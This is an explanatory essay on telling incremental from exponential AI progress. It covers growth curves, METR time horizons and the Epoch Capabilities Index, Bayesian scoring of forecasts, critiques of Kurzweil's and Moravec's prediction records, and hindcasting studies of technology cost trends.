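# Incremental or exponential: how to test forecasts of AI progress

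## What do "incremental" and "exponential" progress mean?

Forecasters usually describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as either incremental or exponential. Progress is incremental if AI systems improve by about the same amount each year. It is exponential if the gains compound, like interest in a savings account, so that each year's gain is larger than the last. The distinction is decades old (the inventor Ray Kurzweil built his forecasts on it), and it matters for planning. If a government prepares for steady gains but the gains compound, its preparations will be out of date within a few years. It may waste a great deal of money preparing for compounding gains that never come.

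Incremental and exponential progress are hard to tell apart because they look alike for a while. Suppose a forecaster who believes in an exponential trend predicts that next year's AI systems will write better software than this year's. She may well be right, but a colleague who follows the field closely and doesn't believe in the trend would make the same prediction. Her success supports the exponential trend only if the colleague would have predicted something different, and we can only know that if we state exactly what each of them expects.

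### Four growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period. A quantity that starts at A₀ and gains b every month stands, after t months, at

A(t) = A₀ + bt

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each equal period. Its hallmark is a constant doubling time, D:

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(t/D)

Something that grows by 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, whether it starts at ten or ten million. Textbooks often write this curve as A₀e^(kt), where k is the growth rate and the doubling time is about 0.69/k.

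Superexponential growth is faster than exponential growth because its doubling time keeps shortening. Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, K, forming an S-shaped curve. The curve stops steepening at its inflection point, where it reaches half of K.

These curves are closer relatives than they look. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology, in which the speed of growth depends on the level already reached:

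dA/dt = kA^r

The exponent r settles the shape. If r is 0, the level has no effect on the speed, and growth is linear. If r is 1, a quantity three times as large grows three times as fast, which is exponential growth. Values between 0 and 1 give something in between (r = ½ produces quadratic growth). Once r exceeds 1, doubling A more than doubles its speed, and the result is hyperbolic growth, a superexponential curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. To get the logistic curve, one takes the exponential equation and subtracts a term for whatever gets in the way, such as overcrowding in an animal population:

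dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Far below the ceiling the subtracted term hardly matters. At the ceiling it cancels the growth entirely.

Ord doubts that anyone working on hyperbolic models expects a real quantity to reach infinity; the usual view is that a hyperbola might fit for a while and then stop fitting. He also points out that growth can be superexponential without becoming infinite on any date. If A grows at a rate of A × log(A), for example, its doubling time keeps shrinking, but A always remains finite.

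Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of the equation because it requires r to be exactly 1. If r is slightly higher or lower, the curve eventually bends away from an exponential. Steady exponential growth is therefore a fairly demanding claim, best read as describing a period with a beginning and probably an end.

### Reading a logarithmic plot

On a logarithmic plot, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiples (100, 200, 400, 800) rather than equal amounts (100, 200, 300). Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth gradually flattens, because each equal addition is a smaller percentage of the growing total. Superexponential growth bends upwards, while logistic growth is almost straight at first and then flattens.

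People who work with logarithmic plots tend to call any straight line on one "linear", even when it represents exponential growth. For example, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a well-known exponential trend, and a note on the trend's limitations refers to a "linear extrapolation" of it (METR, 2026). Two people can therefore agree entirely about the data and still appear to disagree about whether progress is linear.

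### From 60 minutes to 120

Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes, and four months later its successor can handle tasks that take 120 minutes. The task length has grown by 60 minutes, and it has also doubled. Projecting another 60 minutes every four months gives a very different forecast from projecting another doubling every four months.

If growth is linear, the systems gain 15 minutes a month, reaching 240 minutes at month 12 and 420 at month 24. If growth is exponential, the length doubles every four months, reaching 480 minutes at month 12 and 3,840 at month 24, which is 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. The other two curves can pass through the same starting points. In the table's hyperbolic column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (r is about 1.15 in Ord's equation), and the logistic column has a ceiling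 of 960 minutes. All values are in minutes, and the last two columns are rounded.

| Month | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 8 | 180 | 240 | 260 | 225 |
| 12 | 240 | 480 | 630 | 380 |
| 16 | 300 | 960 | 1,730 | 560 |
| 20 | 360 | 1,920 | 5,740 | 720 |
| 24 | 420 | 3,840 | 24,900 | 830 |

For the first four months the linear forecast is slightly higher than the exponential one. At month 2, for example, it gives 90 minutes and the exponential gives 85. At month 8 all four forecasts lie between 180 and 260 minutes, so a result of 220 would be reasonably close to all of them and would do little to show which was best. By month 24 the exponential forecast is nine times the linear one, and the hyperbolic forecast, which rises without limit as it approaches month 40, is more than six times the exponential.

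This is why short-range success proves little. A correct forecast for month 8 shows only that the forecaster had the recent pace about right, which any competent observer could have done. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains why exponential growth surprises people. They tend to expect change in a straight line, but each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so the curve looks slow and then explosive. In the example, the final four months add 1,920 minutes, the same as the level reached by all the earlier progress.

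The difficulty arises with real data too. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements and puts the inflection point in the past, whereas METR sees no slowdown.

### Small steps, sudden jumps and surprises

In ordinary speech, "incremental" often means that progress comes in small steps, and "exponential" suggests sudden leaps. But the size of the steps is a separate question from the shape of the curve, and exponential growth can be gradual. Doubling every four months works out to about 19% a month, or 4% a week, so nobody watching week by week would see a breakthrough at any point in the two years. The weekly steps stay the same size relative to what the systems can already do, but they grow in absolute terms. By the last week of month 24, a 4% gain comes to some 150 minutes, which is more than the total gain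 in the first four months.

Linear growth can come in sudden jumps. A technology that gains 180 minutes overnight once a year, and does not improve in between, still follows the linear trend in the table over the long run.

AI progress comes in steps because capability rises when developers produce a new model. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, which listeners hear as a continuous howl. AI models arrive months apart, so observers see the individual steps. A single large step is weak evidence that the overall trend has become steeper.

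People also call progress "incremental" when experts expected it and "exponential" when it surprised them. But a steady exponential is easy to predict, because its starting value and doubling time determine every later value. This is how a bank can state what a deposit will be worth in thirty years. Whether progress is surprising depends on what people expected. A doubling every four months wouldn't surprise someone who had expected it, while even the linear column would surprise someone who had expected no progress.

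An exponential can therefore consist entirely of small steps that everyone foresaw, so "incremental" and "exponential" are not opposites. This makes it hard to credit a forecast to exponential thinking. An expert with no theory of runaway progress might simply expect next year's percentage improvement to match this year's. She would probably call her view incremental, even though constant percentage growth is exponential. The only way to find out whether she disagrees with a self-described exponentialist is to ask both for figures.

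### Which quantity is growing?

The figures have to be figures for something, and there are three common candidates.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage they get right. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and benchmarks tend to hit that limit within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

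An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates it from results on more than a hundred software tasks. The time horizon does not measure how long a system can work unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

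The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from 41 benchmarks, using estimates of how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

The choice between these measures can determine the shape of the curve before anyone collects data. A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. The time horizon has no such limit, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks, keeping its old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time over the full period was similar,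 at 196 days. Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that capabilities had risen linearly.

The two results are compatible. Epoch AI observed that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a series of models that gains 5 points every few months has a linearly rising score and an exponentially rising time horizon.

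Neither scale is automatically the natural one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal multiples of the time horizon do not represent equal increases in difficulty.

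Exponential growth in the inputs to AI can produce either exponential or linear growth in capability, so rising investment alone doesn't show which is happening. The usual measure of input is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes two ways capability could depend on it. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute produces exponential growth in capability. But if returns diminish, so that each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, the same exponential growth produces only linear progress.

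Claims that skip this step can sound more precise than they are. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses a seven-month doubling time to project that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, but does not specify what "more capable" measures. If it means a time horizon 5,000 times as long, the projection can at least be checked. That still would not make AI 5,000 times as useful, since, as METR warns, doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over.

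### Stating the test

Even a well-defined quantity is measured with error. METR estimates that its time horizons are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for recent models. Its estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

In the example, the exponential forecast for month 12 is 480 minutes and the linear forecast is 240. With a margin of that factor of two, a single reading could match either forecast exactly and still not rule out the other. Even the first rise, from 60 minutes to 120, is no bigger than the margin. The ranges around the two forecasts stop overlapping only at about month 18, when the exponential forecast is about 1,360 minutes and the linear forecast is 330.

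A trend across several models is more reliable than a single measurement, because some errors affect every model alike. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. On a logarithmic plot, a shared error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced one by timing more skilled people on the harder tasks.

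Another problem with waiting for the curves to separate is that the measurements may become unreliable first. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In the example, the exponential forecast reaches 16 hours at month 16, two months before the ranges stop overlapping. A result of "more than 16 hours" at month 18 would still be strong evidence against the linear forecast of five and a half hours, but it could not distinguish the exponential forecast from the hyperbolic one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

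To test a claim of exponential progress, a forecaster has to commit to four things before the results come in: the quantity, the exponential forecast for it, the baseline forecast, and the date by which the two forecasts differ by more than the measurement error. The baseline is what a well-informed person would predict without assuming an exponential trend. It has to be a serious attempt, because a weak baseline would make any forecast look good. In the example, the quantity is the 50% time horizon on a named set of tasks. The exponential forecast starts at 60 minutes and doubles every four months, while the baseline is a straight line that starts at 60 minutes and rises by 15 minutes a month. For a single reading with a twofold margin of error, the date is month 18.

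## When does a correct prediction count as evidence of an exponential trend?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a correct prediction favours an exponential trend over the baseline forecast. It is the probability of the outcome under the exponential trend divided by its probability under the baseline. Suppose a forecaster who expects an exponential trend gives an event an 80% chance, while the baseline gives it 60%. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.80/0.60, or about 1.33. If the baseline had given the event 5%, the ratio would have been 0.80/0.05, or 16.

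### What hits and misses are worth

An observer can use the ratio to revise her odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. An observer who thinks the exponential hypothesis has a 20% chance of being right gives it odds of 1 to 4. A correct prediction raises that chance to 25% (odds of 1 to 3) against the 60% baseline and to 80% (odds of 4 to 1) against the 5% baseline, although the forecaster made the same prediction with the same confidence in both cases.

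Misses follow the same rule, using the chances each side gave of the event not happening.

| Baseline forecast | Did it happen? | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the exponential, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 1.33 | 25% |
| 60% | No | 0.50 | 11% |
| 5% | Yes | 16 | 80% |
| 5% | No | 0.21 | 5% |

With the 60% baseline, a miss lowers the odds by more than a hit raises them, so the forecaster needs two or three hits to make up for each miss. Ten hits in a row would multiply the odds by about 18, roughly as much as a single hit would against the 5% baseline. But if 80% is the right figure, she should expect two misses in ten predictions. Eight hits and two misses multiply the odds by only 2.5. Seven hits and three misses lower them slightly, so a 70% success rate would be very weak evidence against her.

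These sums are also valid only if the predictions are independent. Predictions of faster laptops, faster phones and faster supercomputers all depend on progress in chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If ten predictions are certain to succeed or fail together, all ten coming true is exactly as much evidence as one coming true.

The earlier example of growing task lengths shows how much the date matters. If we treat the twofold measurement error as a 95% range on a logarithmic scale, a measured time horizon above 200 minutes at month 8 has a 70% chance under the forecaster's exponential curve and a 38% chance under the straight line. Correctly predicting that result would multiply the odds of the exponential curve over the straight line by 1.8. A measured horizon above 16 hours at month 24 is almost certain under her curve but has less than a 1% chance under the straight line,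 so correctly predicting it would multiply those odds by more than 100.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil makes a good test case because he published hundreds of dated predictions and attributed them to an exponential law. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more investment, which raises the growth rate. Each method eventually stops improving, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. A series of S-shaped curves can therefore form one long exponential.

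His main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century on a logarithmic scale, and the points curved upwards. He estimated that speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the doubling time shrinks, this is a claim of superexponential growth, which is stronger than a claim of exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

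Kurzweil contrasts this "historical exponential view" with the "intuitive linear view". He argues that most people assume progress will continue at the pace they have recently experienced, which works well enough for predicting a few years ahead but not decades. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress had doubled in the previous ten years, and expected the next 25 years to bring as much progress as a century at the 2001 pace.

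The arithmetic is slightly off unless the doubling time shrinks, as Kurzweil believed it did. With a fixed ten-year doubling time, a century of progress takes about 30 years rather than 25. The bigger problem is that "overall progress" has no unit, so it's hard to see how anyone could check either number the way they could check calculations per second per dollar.

Some of Kurzweil's rivals also expected computer speed to grow exponentially. Gordon Moore of Intel had noted in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 24 months, and by the 1990s any competent chip engineer knew it. A correct prediction about computer speed could therefore be strong evidence against linear growth without showing that Kurzweil was a better forecaster than Intel's engineers.

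### How accurate was Kurzweil?

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil divides the material on 2009 into 147 predictions. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected them to come true within a year or a few years, and he included them in his success rate of 86%. In 2012 the journalist Alex Knapp wrote in Forbes that the predictions for 2009 were mostly inaccurate. *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (33rd Square, 2012) reported that Kurzweil called the headline itself inaccurate and pointed to this count.

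Other people have been much less generous. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split the same material into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine of the eighteen people who offered to help took part, and that 42% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% and 57% respectively.

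Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors who produced 3,078 grades. This time 52% of the grades were "false", 15% "weakly false", 12% "weakly true" and 12% "true", according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, and graded all five false.

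| Assessor | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second panel | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap exists because Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions loosely. For example, he predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct by counting the printer on a person's desk, and added that multi-core chips would soon put several computers in each device. Few readers in 1999 would have understood the prediction that way.

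The volunteers could have erred in the other direction. Readers who commented on Armstrong's results pointed out that some assessors may not have known how far a technology had spread. They also noted that splitting a passage into separate predictions can multiply its failures. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is false, Kurzweil might count one miss where Armstrong counts four. Splitting can multiply hits in the same way. One reader imagined a forecaster making 1,000 predictions about computer performance, one for each consecutive minute. These predictions would almost certainly all come true or all fail.

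These differences are large enough to reverse the conclusion. By Kurzweil's own marking, ten typical predictions would contain about nine hits and one miss. By the grades of Armstrong's first panel, they would contain about four hits, five misses and one that nobody could decide. If the predictions were independent, and each had an 80% chance according to Kurzweil and 60% according to the baseline, his marking would multiply the odds of his law by nearly 7, while the panel's grades would divide them by 10. The 80% and 60% are invented, because Kurzweil mostly wrote flat statements without probabilities and nobody recorded a baseline at the time.

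A success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He also suspected that most people's predictions in 1999 for 2019 would have been a lot worse. His readers asked how to calculate the chance rate, and several objected that any adult beats random guessing, so it would be better to compare Kurzweil with an informed person of the time.

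Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, compared Kurzweil with other futurists, hoping to learn which methods of prediction worked. To avoid choosing the forecasters himself, he took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reviewed those whose predictions were old enough to judge. He marks severely, putting Kurzweil's accuracy below 10% and that of the physicist Michio Kaku, who also relies on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology, at 3%. The reply *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022) recommends the article but judges the track records quite differently. Holden Karnofsky, who examined the records of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and others on his blog Cold Takes, concedes that there is no clear numerical line between a fine hit rate and a bad one, and he had to consider how hard each prediction had looked.

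One of Armstrong's readers proposed a cleaner experiment in which Kurzweil would publish new predictions for ten years ahead, non-experts would immediately mark the ones they agreed with, and everyone would compare results at the end. Another reader remembered accidentally doing something similar by noting agreement or disagreement in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* when it came out. If the reader finds the book, those notes would be a small baseline forecast made without hindsight.

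### Which predictions needed the exponential?

Some of Kurzweil's correct predictions would have been safe to make under almost any view of technology. He predicted that portable computers would be much lighter and thinner in 2009 than ten years earlier, which anyone who had watched the previous ten years could have predicted. Of his predictions for 2019, Armstrong's assessors gave the highest accuracy rating to the one that the existence of a human underclass would remain an issue. In 1999 Kurzweil also predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, with local roads still mostly conventional. The intelligent roads did not appear, but an assessor who scores the two claims separately has to count the one about local roads as correct.

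The science journalist John Rennie made this objection in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2010. He argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal, and that many of his other predictions had so many loopholes that they could hardly fail. For example, Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. Rennie replied that if Kurzweil only meant that computing would move into phones and other small devices, this had already happened, since the BlackBerry smartphone and the Treo both went on sale in 2002. Everybody would assign a probability close to 100% to a forecast that has already come true, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

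Rennie's other main example is Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, which they could use to buy train tickets, send messages and look up phone numbers. By 1987 there were almost three million terminals. An informed observer could easily have expected other countries to follow.

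A numerical forecast of internet use would have been a much better test. Rennie cites World Bank estimates that about 2 million people had internet access in 1990 and 124 million in 2000, which is nearly six doublings in a decade. If Kurzweil had forecast 100 million users by 2000, he would have been close, while someone expecting steady annual additions would probably have been far off.

Kurzweil had already answered similar criticism from the blogger Michael Anissimov, who listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil accused such reviewers of selection bias and of reading his words too narrowly. At that point he counted 108 predictions rather than 147, and rated 102 of them correct or essentially correct. He also defended individual predictions, explaining that he had said glasses with built-in displays would be in use, not that most people would wear them. Rennie found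 it odd that Kurzweil objected to literal readings but relied on his precise wording whenever it helped him. Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article, focusing on the word "foolproof", which the magazine admitted an editor had inserted.

The complaint about selection is fair, because we can learn little about 108 predictions from seven failures chosen by a critic. But Kurzweil's defence of the glasses weakens the prediction as evidence, because the more outcomes count as a success, the more likely the prediction is to succeed even without an exponential trend.

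Kurzweil's predictions about computing power are much harder to explain without an exponential trend. He wrote that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. In his 2001 essay, he estimated that computers were gaining one MIPS (a million instructions per second) per $1,000 every day. At that constant rate, a $1,000 computer would have gained about 3,300 MIPS, or 3.3 billion instructions a second, by the end of 2009. His prediction was hundreds of times higher. Someone who expected linear growth would have given it far less than a 5% chance of coming true.

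Kurzweil marked this prediction correct based on graphics cards. Nvidia's GTX280 peaked at 0.9 trillion calculations a second and cost about $500, and he allowed another $500 for the rest of the computer. Graphics cards reach such speeds only on work that programmers can split into many parallel pieces. By his own account, ordinary business computers still did most of their processing in sequence, usually at more than two billion operations a second. That is about what the straight line would have suggested. Since his law concerns total calculations per dollar, the graphics cards should count. Still, even with a prediction this precise, he could choose the measure afterwards.

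Kurzweil also predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second, by 2009. IBM's Roadrunner had passed one petaflop by then, and IBM expected its 20-petaflop Sequoia to start running in 2012. Kurzweil called the prediction essentially correct, while a critic he quotes called it "wildly, laughably wrong". If speed doubles every year, a three-year delay is an eightfold error. That is a serious miss for someone planning a product, and Kurzweil says that most inventions fail because of bad timing. But the result is still much closer to exponential growth than to linear growth.

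Kurzweil makes a related point about his bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. If a computer first passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but he thinks his vision would deserve more credit than that of critics who expected it to take centuries. He's right if those critics really did expect centuries, but the same result would give his vision no more credit than that of someone who had simply guessed the 2030s.

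Another of Kurzweil's computing predictions was badly wrong. He expected a device costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars to reach 20 petaflops in 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations a second, and concluded that he was off by a factor of about 1,000. The comparison is rough, and it comes from a hostile blog that chose an Apple machine rather than the best-value graphics card. But even if a better choice had narrowed the gap tenfold, a factor of about 100 would remain. Getting from his 2009 prediction to his 2019 one required price-performance to double more than eleven times in ten years. The shortfall is strong evidence against a doubling time of less than a year, though it could be consistent with a slower exponential.

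Predictions about what people would do with computers are harder to sort. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to create most of their text by dictation. They didn't, but he gave himself partial credit because dictation software had just become popular on phones. In 2020, one of Armstrong's readers thought that Kurzweil's software predictions had held up better than those about hardware and biology. Good speech recognition and translation had arrived roughly a decade late, but the reader doubted that anyone extrapolating from the methods of 1999 would have expected them even then. That would count in Kurzweil's favour, although he could not tell from faster computers alone when the software would be good enough.

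### Faster computers and human-like machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, ran into the same problem when he forecast human-like machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that ten trillion operations a second would match the human brain. He projected that a supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The hardware arrived early. The supercomputer Roadrunner was about 100 times faster than the one he had projected, and by 2009, according to Kurzweil, a graphics card costing about $500 could perform two trillion calculations a second.

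Robots advanced more slowly than Moravec predicted in 1999. He wrote in *Scientific American* that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with mental abilities rather like a lizard's, that would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2010 people could buy a small robot that vacuumed, but not one that did all these chores. Moravec also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years of 1988, which is 2038, so it is too early to mark that prediction wrong.

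A forecast like Moravec's depends on the hardware arriving and on engineers knowing how to turn it into the promised ability. Suppose he had been 90% sure of the hardware and, given the hardware, 50% sure of the robots. The chance of getting the robots on time would be 0.90 × 0.50, or 45%. If the hardware arrives and the robots don't, that is evidence against the assumption that ability follows computing power on a known schedule, not against the trend in computing power. A perfect record of predicting hardware would not have raised the 50% either.

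### Why computing forecasts did well

Kurzweil and Moravec both chose to write about computing, so we can't tell from their records whether computing is easier to forecast than other fields. A 2002 study by Richard Albright allows that comparison. He examined 100 technologies that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in *The Year 2000* (1967) as likely to appear by the end of the century. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was reviewing old long-range forecasts, eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds in a range of sciences independently graded the forecasts on a five-point scale. The top grade, "Bingo", was for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true. Open Philanthropy thought the method sound enough that repeating the work would add little.

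The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to the underlying technologies, which had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful for decades. Kahn and Wiener could assume that this would continue and ask what it would make possible, but they had no such trend to rely on in other fields.

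The comparison is useful because the same two people made all the forecasts and the same panel graded them, so if the panel was generous, it was presumably generous in every field. But the comparison doesn't show that the computing forecasts needed exponential growth to come true. Kahn and Wiener listed things such as home computers and two-way pocket phones, mostly without saying how fast or how cheap they would be. Slower, steady improvement might also have produced some of them by 2000. To judge how strongly these successes favour exponential growth, we would need to work out when a forecaster in 1967 who assumed linear progress would have expected a phone to fit in a pocket.

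## How have expert judgement and trend extrapolation compared in other technologies?

Kahn and Wiener forecast best in computing and communications, where they had a long, steady trend to rely on. Researchers have tried to test how well such trends predict without expert judgement by hindcasting. They pick a past year, apply a simple rule to the data up to that year, and compare the resulting forecast with what happened. This avoids most of the trouble with Kurzweil's record, because every forecast is a number that nobody can reinterpret afterwards.

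### Simple rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and used them to test six rules for predicting cost (*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, 2013). Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. A third rule related cost to annual production, to capture economies of scale, and the other three combined these rules or added a time lag.

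Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The choice of rule made little difference, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A more complex rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

Moore's and Wright's laws sound like rival theories. The first implies that costs fall whatever anyone does, the second that they stop falling if production stops. But Wright's law has the form

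cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

and if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, this becomes

cost = B × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of decline of w × g. For example, if each doubling of production cuts costs by 20% and production grows by 30% a year, costs fall by about 8% a year. Nagy and colleagues credit this explanation to an earlier researcher, Sahal, and found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also puts Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

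A steady exponential fall in cost may require production to grow exponentially, much as Moore's law for chips required a growing research effort. A forecaster who looks only at the cost curve won't know how much the fall depends on growing production until that growth slows.

### How wrong should a trend forecast be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a margin of error for forecasts that extrapolate cost trends. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if costs rise unexpectedly this year, next year starts from the higher level.

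Let s be the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes on record, and T the number of years ahead. The forecaster averages the m past changes to estimate the drift, then projects it forward from today's cost. T new shocks will arrive before the target date, and if they are independent their variances add up to s²T. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly off. An average of m independent changes has a variance of s²/m, and projecting it over T years multiplies the error by T and its variance by T². Since the past shocks are independent of the future ones, the two parts add:

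variance of the forecast error = s²(T + T²/m)

With s = 0.2, ten years of changes (m = 10) and a forecast five years ahead (T = 5), the variance is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.30. The square root is about 0.55, and e^0.55 is about 1.7, so the forecast will typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7. At 20 years ahead, the factor is about 4.7. When the forecast horizon T is longer than the record m, most of the error comes from misestimating the slope.

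In Farmer and Lafond's test, the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicts, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to push in the same direction. They added a parameter for this correlation and set it to 0.63 to match the errors. In the worked example, this raises the typical factor from 1.7 to about 2.0. If the forecaster also has to estimate s from the same ten years, the factor rises to about 2.2 and very large misses become more common than a normal distribution would suggest.

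With that correction, the model did well. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of data for each. Errors were larger the further ahead the forecast, and grew about as much as predicted. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied.

Neither study tested a straight-line rule, so they don't directly show that exponential forecasts beat linear ones. But the cost trends that Farmer and Lafond report show where the difference would matter. The cost of beer in Japan fell by about 3% a year. Over ten years, the amount of beer a given sum buys would grow by 35% if the trend is exponential and by 30% if each year adds the same amount as the first. With ten years of data, the typical forecast error is about 25%, which is too large to tell the two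 apart. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year. Over ten years, the exponential trend gives almost 150 times as many transistors per dollar, while the straight line gives 7.5 times as many. The typical error for transistors is a factor of three, far smaller than the twentyfold gap between the two forecasts.

### Experts and models on energy costs

Jing Meng and three colleagues compared expert forecasts with trend models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). In an expert elicitation, specialists give a best guess and a likely range for some future value. The researchers studied six energy technologies that had both past elicitations and known later costs. They also made forecasts from various past years using four models, some based on Wright's law and some on Moore's law, and compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

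The models outperformed the experts, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a research centre involved in the work. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the actual cost, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. This is consistent with earlier reviews, which *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes often find experts' forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

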